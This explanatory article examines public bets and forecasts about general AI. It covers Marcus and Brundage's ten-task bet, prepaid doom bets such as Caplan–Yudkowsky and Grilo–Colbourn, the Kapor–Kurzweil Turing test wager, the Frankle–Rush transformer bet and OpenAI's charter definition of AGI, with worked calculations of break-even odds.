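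Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky partly agrees, writing that the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test". They disagree about how much can be tested. Marcus thinks medicine, business and robotics mostly can't be, so the proof will change little in those fields. Yudkowsky thinks improvements to AI itself can be, since developers can measure whether a new model is better, and he thinks progress there would eventually reach everything else. Williams considers it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

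Large gains in fields without good ways to check answers would count against Marcus's view, and several years of rapid progress in mathematics without much acceleration in AI research would count against Yudkowsky's. Neither gave a date or a measure for his view when he responded to the proof.

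## Gary Marcus's task lists and his bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has given dates and measures for other claims. In 2022 and 2024 he published lists of tasks he predicted AI would not be able to do by a certain year. Ten of these tasks became the terms of a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI for six years.

### Five predictions for 2029

In May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. He took AGI to mean any flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. To make this checkable, he adapted five predictions that he and Davis had just written. In 2029, according to these, AI would still be unable to

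1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or from conversations with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together;
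5. convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. Two years later Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, and called this a clarification. The requirement is a fair reading of a bet about general intelligence, but adding it would have materially changed the bet if anyone had already accepted the original terms.

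The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake within hours, and other supporters soon brought the pool to $500,000. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on his website, and Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, thought the tests would mark real progress (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was happy with Marcus's definition. Musk never replied, even though people trying to build AGI found the terms reasonable.

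Marcus expected to win because he thought deep learning handled rare situations too badly to reach AGI by itself. The bet would not have tested this explanation, because its terms covered AI of any kind.

### From fourteen tasks to ten

In April 2024 Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus responded with a list of fourteen tasks he thought AI could not yet do. Ordinary people do eleven of them, such as babysitting in an unfamiliar home or picking up a new video game. The other three were writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. He conceded that AI might manage a few of the fourteen by the end of 2025 but predicted that it would not manage them all.

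The three elite tasks were a fair answer to Musk, since one task that the best humans can do and AI can't would refute his "smarter than any one human" claim. They work less well as a test of AGI, because almost nobody can do any of them.

Marcus and Brundage published their bet, which draws on both lists, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. They dropped every task that requires physical action, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on hardware and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That left four tasks from the 2022 list and seven from the 2024 list, with the film task on both.

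| Task | List | What the judges still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarize it without inventing anything | Both | How to test for knowing when to laugh |
| Answer questions about new novels | 2022 | How many right answers count as "reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries up to the standard of *New York Times* obituaries | 2024 | Which hallucinations are "obvious" |
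| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 | Which games "almost any" includes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 | How many briefs in a row |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 2022 | How hard a program, and how thorough a search for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | 2024 | Who compares it with past winners |
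| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 | The same |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | 2024 | Whether mathematics counts |
| Convert published proofs into checkable form | 2022 | How much background reading a proof may require |

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The two men must agree on a panel of judges, which has broad discretion and may take months to decide.

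The judges are supposed to decide whether each task is technically feasible with around $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of effort. AI can therefore be credited with a task that nobody has tried, for instance because it has no commercial value. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in AGI.

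### Was Brundage 91 percent sure?

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. Marcus's is about 9 percent, which means he could have accepted the bet even if he expected to lose it.

Two things weaken the inference that Brundage was at least 91 percent confident. First, in a note later added to the terms, he and Marcus attribute the odds to Brundage's strong confidence, but also describe the bet as a trackable test of views he had already stated. Someone who mainly wants to make his views testable may accept worse odds than he could get elsewhere. The two also advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Second, in January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance. At that probability, he would lose more than $16,000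 on average under the stated terms.

The charity pledges matter more. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. Suppose Brundage would have given his $20,000 to a favourite charity anyway, and Marcus would otherwise have given nothing. Suppose also that Brundage thinks a dollar does 80 percent as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. If Brundage wins, his charity gets an extra $2,000. If he loses, Marcus's charity gets all $22,000, which Brundage values at $17,600, so he loses the equivalent of $2,400. He would then break even with a 2,400/4,400, or about 55 percent, chance of winning. He needs a 91 percent chance only if he thinks money given to Marcus's charity does no good.

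### Seven tasks are not enough

Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the tasks on the list to win. Excluding the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks leaves only seven, so AI must do at least one of those three.

This makes a high probability hard to justify. Even if success on the other seven tasks were certain and the three elite tasks were independent, Brundage would need a 55 percent chance on each elite task to have a 91 percent chance of winning. If the chance were 90 percent on each of the seven and 30 percent on each elite task, he would win about 40 percent of the time. The tasks are not actually independent, since a better model would probably do better on several of them, but he would still need at least one elite success.

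The Nobel task may be the hardest to win in time, because scientists often need years to recognize that a discovery has changed their field, and the judges may have only months. It is also difficult to prove that AI could make such a discovery. A panel that hasn't seen AI write a legal brief could still believe it is able to, but the panel could hardly credit AI with a paradigm-shifting discovery that nobody has made.

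One reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement suggested AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose developers had just won a Nobel Prize. But people chose that problem and built a specialized system for it, while the bet requires "little or no human involvement". Marcus had already quoted the Berkeley professor Jennifer Listgarten in April 2024 arguing that protein structure was perhaps the only problem in biology that DeepMind could have solved so well. A judge might consider the Riemann proof equal to Nobel-level work, but Alpöge says he guided Claude.

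For books and screenplays, the same reader proposed mixing AI texts with award-winning human ones that the judges had not read. AI would pass if the judges grouped its work with the winners. This test is much better than asking whether a novel feels like a Pulitzer winner, although it requires winners that the judges don't already know.

The budget helps Brundage to some extent. Willison (2026) recorded GPT-6 Astra's launch price as $50 per million output tokens, so $1 million would pay for about 150,000 drafts of a 100,000-word novel if the model did no extra reasoning. But a person or a model would still have to find the best draft. Using a person would be human involvement, and a model would need the judgement of a very good editor.

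### The other seven tasks in 2026

Some of the strongest evidence for Brundage's side concerns the video-game task, since Astra scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. But that benchmark's games are played on a small grid, and "almost any new video game" should include long adventures and strategy games.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Models took their own notes over ten playthroughs. They still struggled when Epoch AI gave them all the tactical advice one experienced player could think of. They also tried few kinds of card deck, and newer models showed no clear tendency to explore more. Epoch AI published these results before Astra came out, and a board game isn't a video game, but it requires the same kind of learning.

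The words "reliably" and "bug-free" set the standard for the code task. If a model makes one mistake per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. To produce a flawless program nine times out of ten, the model must average at most one mistake per 95,000 lines. Few professional programmers would meet that standard, and testing cannot prove that a program is bug-free. One reader pointed out that the terms also ignore difficulty, since an operating-system kernel is far harder to write than a blogging site of the same length.

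The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a prominent example from July 2026. However, a port translates existing code, which specifies what the new program must do far more exactly than plain language can. The bet requires a program written from a description, perhaps a non-programmer's, so the model has to work out what the person wants as well as write correct code.

The proof task has the clearest test. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to its original wording, and Marcus and Brundage softened the terms after Litt discussed it with Davis. The AI would get 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and have to convert the proofs in all of them. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. The announcement doesn't specify that number.

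A system that converts 95 percent of such papers correctly would get a perfect score on 20 of them only 36 percent of the time, and it would need a success rate of nearly 97 percent for an even chance. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can write formal mathematics on a huge scale, but Alpöge and Claude published code without a readable proof, while the bet requires AI to start from readable proofs that other people wrote. Alpöge and Claude also chose their own problem, so the result is weak evidence of how many of 20 assigned papers a model would convert.

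Legal briefs and obituaries look easier under these terms than they did in April 2024. A developer could use the ten person-weeks to connect a model to a legal database and have software look up every case it cites. That should stop invented cases, although a real case might still not support the argument. Another reader of the announcement worried about cherry-picking, because a model that invents cases half the time will sometimes produce a brief with no invented cases. The judges could prevent this by choosing the assignments themselves and marking every answer.

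Each test on films and novels needs new works, since a model may have read reviews of older ones. When readers discussed an ambiguous death in *No Country for Old Men*, Marcus replied that if he were a judge, "and I am not", he would accept "hard to say" with considerations on each side. This standard is sensible, but the panel doesn't have to follow it.

### Who is keeping score?

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) said with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. In September 2025, the Manifold prediction market *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* still gave a 28 percent chance that an AI would. At the end of the year, Marcus himself counted his prediction as correct, writing that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)".

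On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. The next day, he wrote in a post about Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress. gleem and others quote the post in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

Marcus may be right if the judges read words such as "reliably" and "almost any" strictly. But he is a party to the bet, and "approximately zero" is his impression rather than a test result. Nobody appears to have tested a system on the ten tasks under the agreed terms. Brundage does not seem to have published his own assessment, and by early December 2026 the two men had apparently not named any judges.

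In autumn 2025, when forecasters last looked closely at the bet, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put Marcus's chance of winning at 85.5 percent. That estimate predates the 2026 models, so the current probability could be quite different, though the bet still requires an elite success.

In January 2025, users of the same forecasting site, Metaculus, put a 96 percent chance on AI doing more than two of Marcus's five 2022 tasks before 2030. They therefore expected him to win the bet that Brundage accepted but lose something close to the bet that Musk ignored. The two extra years explain some of the difference, but the newer terms are also much harder to meet.

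### Did Marcus move the goalposts?

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of tasks that AI had to complete rose from three in five to eight in ten, and the new list included work that few humans can do. These changes seem to make the test for AGI harder, but Marcus also removed the cooking task and agreed to an easier version of the proof task. Brundage accepted the terms before anyone knew the result, so Marcus did not change a standard that AI had already met.

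Marcus has been less careful outside these lists. In 2022 he offered to bet Scott Alexander that within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. The offer set a deadline but didn't specify how many failures would count as "lots". In August 2025 Marcus wrote that GPT-5 would have impressed him if the community had not found "boatloads of ridiculous errors" within a week. A model with hundreds of millions of users could make very few errors per answer and still fail this test.

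Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra, an OpenAI product, creates and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive computations, because he had argued for such models for nearly a decade. In the same post, he regretted that outsiders didn't know much about how Astra worked, and he called his whole assessment very tentative.

The claim fits his earlier position. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he thought language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could. If a system succeeds because it uses symbolic models, it succeeds by using what he had said the field needed. But if Astra had failed, he could have cited the failure as proof that language models are a dead end. The result supports him only if he can show that the symbolic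 models come from something other than scale.

OpenAI could help settle this by explaining where these models come from. If its engineers built a separate symbolic component into Astra, Marcus has a good case. If an ordinary network learned to write such models after more training, scaling produced an ability that he had said it could not. Testing Astra without letting it run code would also show how much of its success depends on conventional programs. Marcus thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected Astra to do best where its answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended work. Those expectations are more useful than the claim of vindication because others can check them.

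The bet cannot settle whether scaling reaches general AI either. If a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose $2,000, but his theory would gain support. If every approach falls short by the end of 2027, he will win, but that would not show that scaling must fail later. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he describes scaling laws as empirical observations, like Moore's law, and argues that the trend has begun to fade. A test of that claim would compare larger and smaller versions of the same kind of model.

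### The exchange in *Nature*

The opposite complaint is that proponents weaken the definition of AGI until existing systems meet it. In 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that human-level AI already exists. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply there and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by redefining AGI as good performance on benchmarks, including the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

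For the original meaning of AGI, they cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They add that AGI has always implied flexibility and reliability in unfamiliar situations. Marcus had already included both qualities in the definition he offered Musk in 2022, which supports him here. Chen and colleagues can reply that the Turing test dates from 1950, decades before anyone spoke of AGI, so they did not invent an easier standard to suit current models. Still, it is a weak test of general ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

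They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to recognise people in photographs, even new ones, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly. In a study of news reliability, language models often agreed with people about which sources to trust, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

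The news study is good evidence that the models judged differently, but the difference appeared in their behaviour. A broader test with sparse or conflicting evidence would have exposed it without anyone looking inside the models. Similarly, the pigeons showed no flexibility only because the experiment tested a single skill. Both examples are reasons to distrust narrow tests, but they don't show that behaviour can never establish general intelligence.

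Marcus needs that distinction because all ten tasks in his bet measure behaviour. If behaviour were never good evidence of general intelligence, a system could write the obituaries, convert the proofs and produce the Pulitzer-calibre novel, and he could still say it was only approximating intelligence. But he has already agreed with Brundage that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, however the system did it.

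## Open bets, refused offers and the difficulty of betting on general AI

Brundage was unusual in accepting a bet. Most people who expect AGI within a few years do not bet on it, and they can have good reasons not to even if their forecasts are sincere.

### Why a believer might refuse

Someone who bets on AGI and wins may get nothing useful. If AGI kills everyone, nobody can collect, and if it makes everyone rich, a few thousand dollars will hardly matter. A bet can also tie up money for years. Nathan Helm-Burger, who bet on Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, staked $1,500 to win $500 by 2030. If he set his stake aside, winning would earn him less than 4 percent a year on it. Over that time, the other party may also die, go broke or refuse to pay.

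These problems raise the probability at which a bet is worth taking. If the believer values each dollar of winnings at only a fraction s of a dollar today, then

break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + s × opponent's stake)

With equal stakes, a bettor needs a 50 percent chance of winning to break even if a dollar won is worth as much to them as a dollar lost, and an 80 percent chance if it is worth only 25 cents. Someone who believes AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving by some date should therefore refuse an even bet on it in the second case.

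In January 2025, Vasco Grilo, who donates to animal-welfare charities, offered a bet in Grilo (2025), *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* He would pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and receive the same amount if it didn't. He wrote to several prominent people who were worried about AI, but reported "no success so far". Anyone who took the bet could collect only if superintelligence arrived in time, they survived it, and Metaculus was still running and resolved the question by the deadline.

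Better odds can make up for this. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, will either win $5,000 from Caplan or lose $1,000 to him. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. He breaks even if his chance of winning is 17 percent, or 29 percent if he expects the winnings to be worth half as much to him. He also let Caplan judge the bet.

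### Paying the believer first

The economist Garett Jones suggested another remedy in 2012. The forum post *Betting on bad futures* explains it using Alice, who thinks the world will end soon, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob pays Alice now. If the world doesn't end, she pays him back more than he gave her. If it does, she has already been able to spend the money.

Suppose Alice receives $1 now and must repay m dollars, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in T years. If p is her probability that it won't, and r is the real interest rate at which she discounts later money, the repayment costs her (1 − p) × m/(1 + r)^T in today's money. She breaks even when this equals the dollar she received:

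break-even probability = 1 − (1 + r)^T / m

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet of this kind. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended as long as biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world.

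Greg Colbourn, an investor who wants to stop AI development, made a much larger bet in 2024. He expected AGI within five years, with about a 90 percent chance that it would then cause doom. Under the terms described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Despite the title, the terms do not require AI to be the cause of death.

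Both believers have to repay double, but Yudkowsky has 13 years to do it and Colbourn has about 3.67, so the two bets imply very different things.

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky's break-even | Colbourn's break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Profitable even at 0% | 29% |

Caplan described his bet with Yudkowsky as primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below about 5.5 percent, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. The bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought the end of the world was.

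Colbourn's bet is more informative. In the discussion below Grilo's post, he put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50 percent. At 5 percent interest, the expected repayment is worth about €8,400 today, so he comes out about €1,600 ahead. Grilo calculated at the same interest rate that, to break even, he needed to get back an average of at least 60 percent of what Colbourn would owe him. He expected 90 percent. Since he put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, almost all of the other 10 percent was the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

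### Would a loan be better?

A commenter named Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet even given his own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about €15,000 four years later. Like the bet, a loan needs repaying only if the world survives, so the probability of doom doesn't affect which is cheaper. Any loan at less than about 21 percent a year above inflation would have cost less than the bet.

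Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10 percent, but the rate might rise. If it stayed at 10 percent, he would owe about €14,200 instead of €20,000 plus inflation. He said he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, and would rather have bet against an enemy of AI safety than someone broadly on his side. He also hoped that his start-up and cryptocurrency investments would more than double by the repayment date, and an investor confident of that could take the bet without believing in doom.

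The bet is therefore good evidence that Colbourn is sincerely worried, but weak evidence of any particular probability. Another commenter thought this was a general problem, because people who accept a financial loss for publicity make it harder to infer beliefs from bets.

Securing repayment is even harder. The skeptic wants a guarantee, but a believer who locks away €20,000 to provide one gives up €20,000 to get €10,000. Yudkowsky made this objection to Colbourn's plans, and it seems right for money the believer would otherwise have spent before the end. Prepaid bets work best when the skeptic trusts the believer, which limits their size. Colbourn was prepared to bet up to $250,000 and considered using a house as collateral, but he had heard that a court might not enforce such a contract.

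In 2026 Colbourn also took Caplan's original terms, receiving $250 and agreeing to repay $500 on 1 January 2030. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since Yudkowsky. He also says he has never met an AI doomer who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously.

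Caplan's point has some force against people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years, but much less against those who consider it merely possible. Solving the formula for m gives the largest repayment a believer should accept, (1 + r)^T/(1 − p). Over 3.67 years at 5 percent interest, someone who gives extinction a 20 percent chance should agree to repay at most 1.5 times the money, so they can be very worried and still refuse to repay double.

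These bets are also about survival, not whether AGI arrives. Someone who is certain of AGI by 2027 but gives it only a 10 percent chance of killing everyone should take Grilo's side. A skeptic could bet on AGI itself by paying up front and being repaid only if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline, but the two parties would then have to agree on what counts as AGI.

### Settling on the odds

Besiroglu's proposal pays out before anyone knows the answer. As Tamay (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, describes it, the procedure works as follows.

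1. Two people bet on a distant event at agreed odds.
2. After a fixed period, each privately reports their current odds to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at once.
3. They can then end the bet. The person whose side the average of the two reports has moved towards receives money in proportion to the movement.
4. To discourage lying, each must accept follow-up bets at the odds they reported.

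His example used a five-year period. When he and Barnett offered their bet on milestones, they let takers choose repeated two-year contracts of this kind.

Suppose Anna bets Ben $1,000 at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2045. Two years later, Anna reports a probability of 70 percent and Ben reports 40 percent. The average is 55 percent, which makes Anna's side of the $2,000 pot worth $1,100, so Ben pays her $100. Anna gets the money while it is still useful, and neither has to wait until 2045.

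A commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that Ben could owe Anna money even if neither had changed their mind. If Anna had believed 80 percent all along and Ben 40 percent, the average would be 60 percent and Ben would owe $200. Besiroglu replied that a bettor who gets favourable odds has an advantage in any bet. That is true, but an ordinary bet is settled by the event, whereas here Anna can collect because her initial estimate was more extreme. Another commenter, Dagon, preferred to look for near-term events on which the two people disagree. The procedure also helps little if AGI arrives suddenly, because the odds might not move much beforehand.

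### Two hours with a machine

The oldest open bet in the dispute avoids the payment problem by sending all the stakes to charity. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes of $20,000 go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

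Turing left many details of his test open, and Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fills them in. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate, which adds up to 24 hours of conversation. All the candidates may lie about themselves. To pass, the computer must

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people.

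A three-member committee picks the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint someone in their place, and those two members choose the third. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, is to hold a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil can call for an earlier one if he pays for it.

These conditions are demanding even for a perfect imitation. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so they rank the four candidates at random and each calls only the lowest one a machine. The computer would pass a trial only 56 percent of the time. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. It would have a 92 percent chance of passing at least one of three, but only an 18 percent chance of passing all three. The committee should settle the number before the final session.

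AI systems have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, it had been told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and its share fell to 36 percent without those instructions.

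In a later replication that allowed 15 minutes, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time, the same as Llama's share after five minutes (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

The judges in these studies were students and paid online participants. In the five-minute version, 23 percent of them mistook ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes such tests as very simple versions of the Turing test on which people do badly. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that fooling many people some of the time doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge. In two hours, such a judge could return to earlier answers, teach the candidate a new game, or ask it to explain a joke from the first ten minutes. Nobody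 can infer the result of a two-hour interview from a chat of five or 15 minutes.

When the organizers of another contest declared in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil said he hadn't won his bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

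Kapor could also win on a technicality. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* predicted that nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass, because developers want honest models. Jones and Bergen's results make this less likely, since a written prompt was enough to make an ordinary model pose convincingly as a person. But the machine must do so for two hours, which includes hiding that it knows far more than any human.

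No session under the rules of Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor appears to have taken place by early December 2026. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60 percent chance. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass. If Kurzweil wins, it will probably be because of language models, which are the systems closest to passing today, rather than programs developed by reverse-engineering the human brain, as he had argued.

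### Is attention all you need?

The open bet closest to the scaling dispute is about the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its attention mechanism lets a model weigh all the earlier tokens directly when it predicts the next one. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* records a bet between AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on "most benchmarked tasks" in language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush that it won't.

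The date is exact, but "Transformer-like" and "most benchmarked tasks" are open to interpretation. On Manifold, one user asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with layers that compress the text so far into a fixed-size summary. Another user thought they should count as transformers, but the proposition doesn't settle it. The leading companies also keep the designs of their best models secret, so a judge may have to rely on models with public designs.

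This uncertainty may help explain why forecasters disagreed so much. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98 percent in October 2025, with only 19 forecasters. Manifold's market stood at 56 percent in August 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. One trader stopped betting against transformers because he now expected researchers to work on better reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. With less than a month to go, Frankle looks likely to win, unless a hybrid is in the lead and the judges decide that hybrids don't count as transformers.

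A win for Frankle would be only weak evidence that transformers are enough for AGI, since the best architecture available in 2027 could still fall far short. Suppose a reader gives the strong scaling hypothesis a 40 percent chance, and thinks transformers are 95 percent likely to keep their lead if the hypothesis is true and 85 percent likely if it is false. A win for Frankle would raise the 40 percent to only about 43. A win for Rush would lower it to about 18, because it would suggest that a new idea had achieved what more scale could not.

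### Millions that nobody won

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million moments later. Musk does not appear to have accepted either offer. The deadline passed without such a system, so he would have lost on any ordinary reading of his words.

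Musk may have believed his forecast even though he didn't accept the bets. Anyone who thinks an outcome is more likely than not should expect to make money by betting on it at even stakes, but $10 million was less than a hundredth of a percent of his fortune, and accepting would have given a critic a great deal of attention. The offers also lacked an agreed test of "smarter than any one human", on which the result would have depended.

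Musk's silence is weak evidence that he was insincere, because he would probably have ignored the offers either way. If he had a 95 percent chance of ignoring them when sincere and a 99 percent chance when not, someone who thought him 50 percent likely to be sincere should lower that only to 49 percent. Accepting would have been much stronger evidence, favouring sincerity by 5 to 1. A public offer isn't strong evidence about the person making it either, since it costs nothing unless someone accepts. Marcus had more reason than most to expect silence, because Musk had ignored his offer in 2022.

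### Probabilities without stakes

A forecaster who doesn't want to bet can still publish a probability, a deadline and a way to decide the outcome. Ren and Khoja (2025) did this for several dozen events in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and expect AI to surpass almost all human intellectual labor within "a handful of years". These are some of their nearer-term predictions.

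| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Judge or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete software tasks that take people at least 8 hours, in half of attempts | March 2027 | 90% | METR or another public evaluation |
| AI writes persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | End of 2027 | 85% | None named |
| AI can replace a remote worker and carry out projects alone for weeks | End of 2027 | 65% | None named |
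| AI outperforms most mathematicians in every area of mathematics | End of 2028 | 40% | Daniel Litt |
| AI writes a number theory paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, without detailed guidance | End of 2029 | 85% | Daniel Litt |

The prediction about software tasks came true early. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Riemann proof does not meet the condition for a number theory paper, because Alpöge guided Claude and no readable version has been published. The prediction about remote workers is the closest to AGI, but it has no judge. Ren and Khoja would also count a system that a company uses only internally, which outsiders might be unable to check.

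Ren and Khoja write that they are "willing to place" these probabilities, but they name no stakes or opponents. They ask people who disagree to publish their own predictions. Someone who believes an event is 65 percent likely should be happy to risk $60 to win $40 on it, so a skeptic could turn most of the list into bets by offering such odds.

They also framed a question about catastrophe so that someone who thinks the risk is high could collect on a bet after a narrow escape, which a bet on extinction doesn't allow. They give an 80 percent chance that, by 2060, historians will agree that humanity faced more than a 33 percent risk of a catastrophe killing over 95 percent of people between 2025 and 2055. AIs acting as historians would count if they had become the accepted authorities. But bettors would have to wait more than 30 years, and historians still disagree about how close the Cuban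 missile crisis came to nuclear war.

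## Definitions of general AI in charters and contracts

People who bet on AI can avoid defining AGI by naming milestones instead, but OpenAI and Microsoft used the term itself in their partnership agreements. From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until OpenAI built AGI, so billions of dollars came to depend on what the term meant and who could declare that it applied.

### The charter's definition

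OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns what systems do rather than what they understand, which should make it easier to test, but nobody can measure three of its terms as written.

Whether an AI outperforms people at "most" work depends on how the work is measured. Suppose an economy has 60 people in physical jobs who earn $30,000 each and 40 people in desk jobs who earn $90,000 each. An AI that outperforms people at all of the desk work and none of the physical work would outperform them at 67 percent of the work if it is measured by pay, but only 40 percent if it is measured by number of workers.

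To "outperform" humans could mean doing better than an average worker or better than the best in the field, and the measure could be quality, speed or cost. An AI translator that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional at a thousandth of the price outperforms the professional on cost but not on quality.

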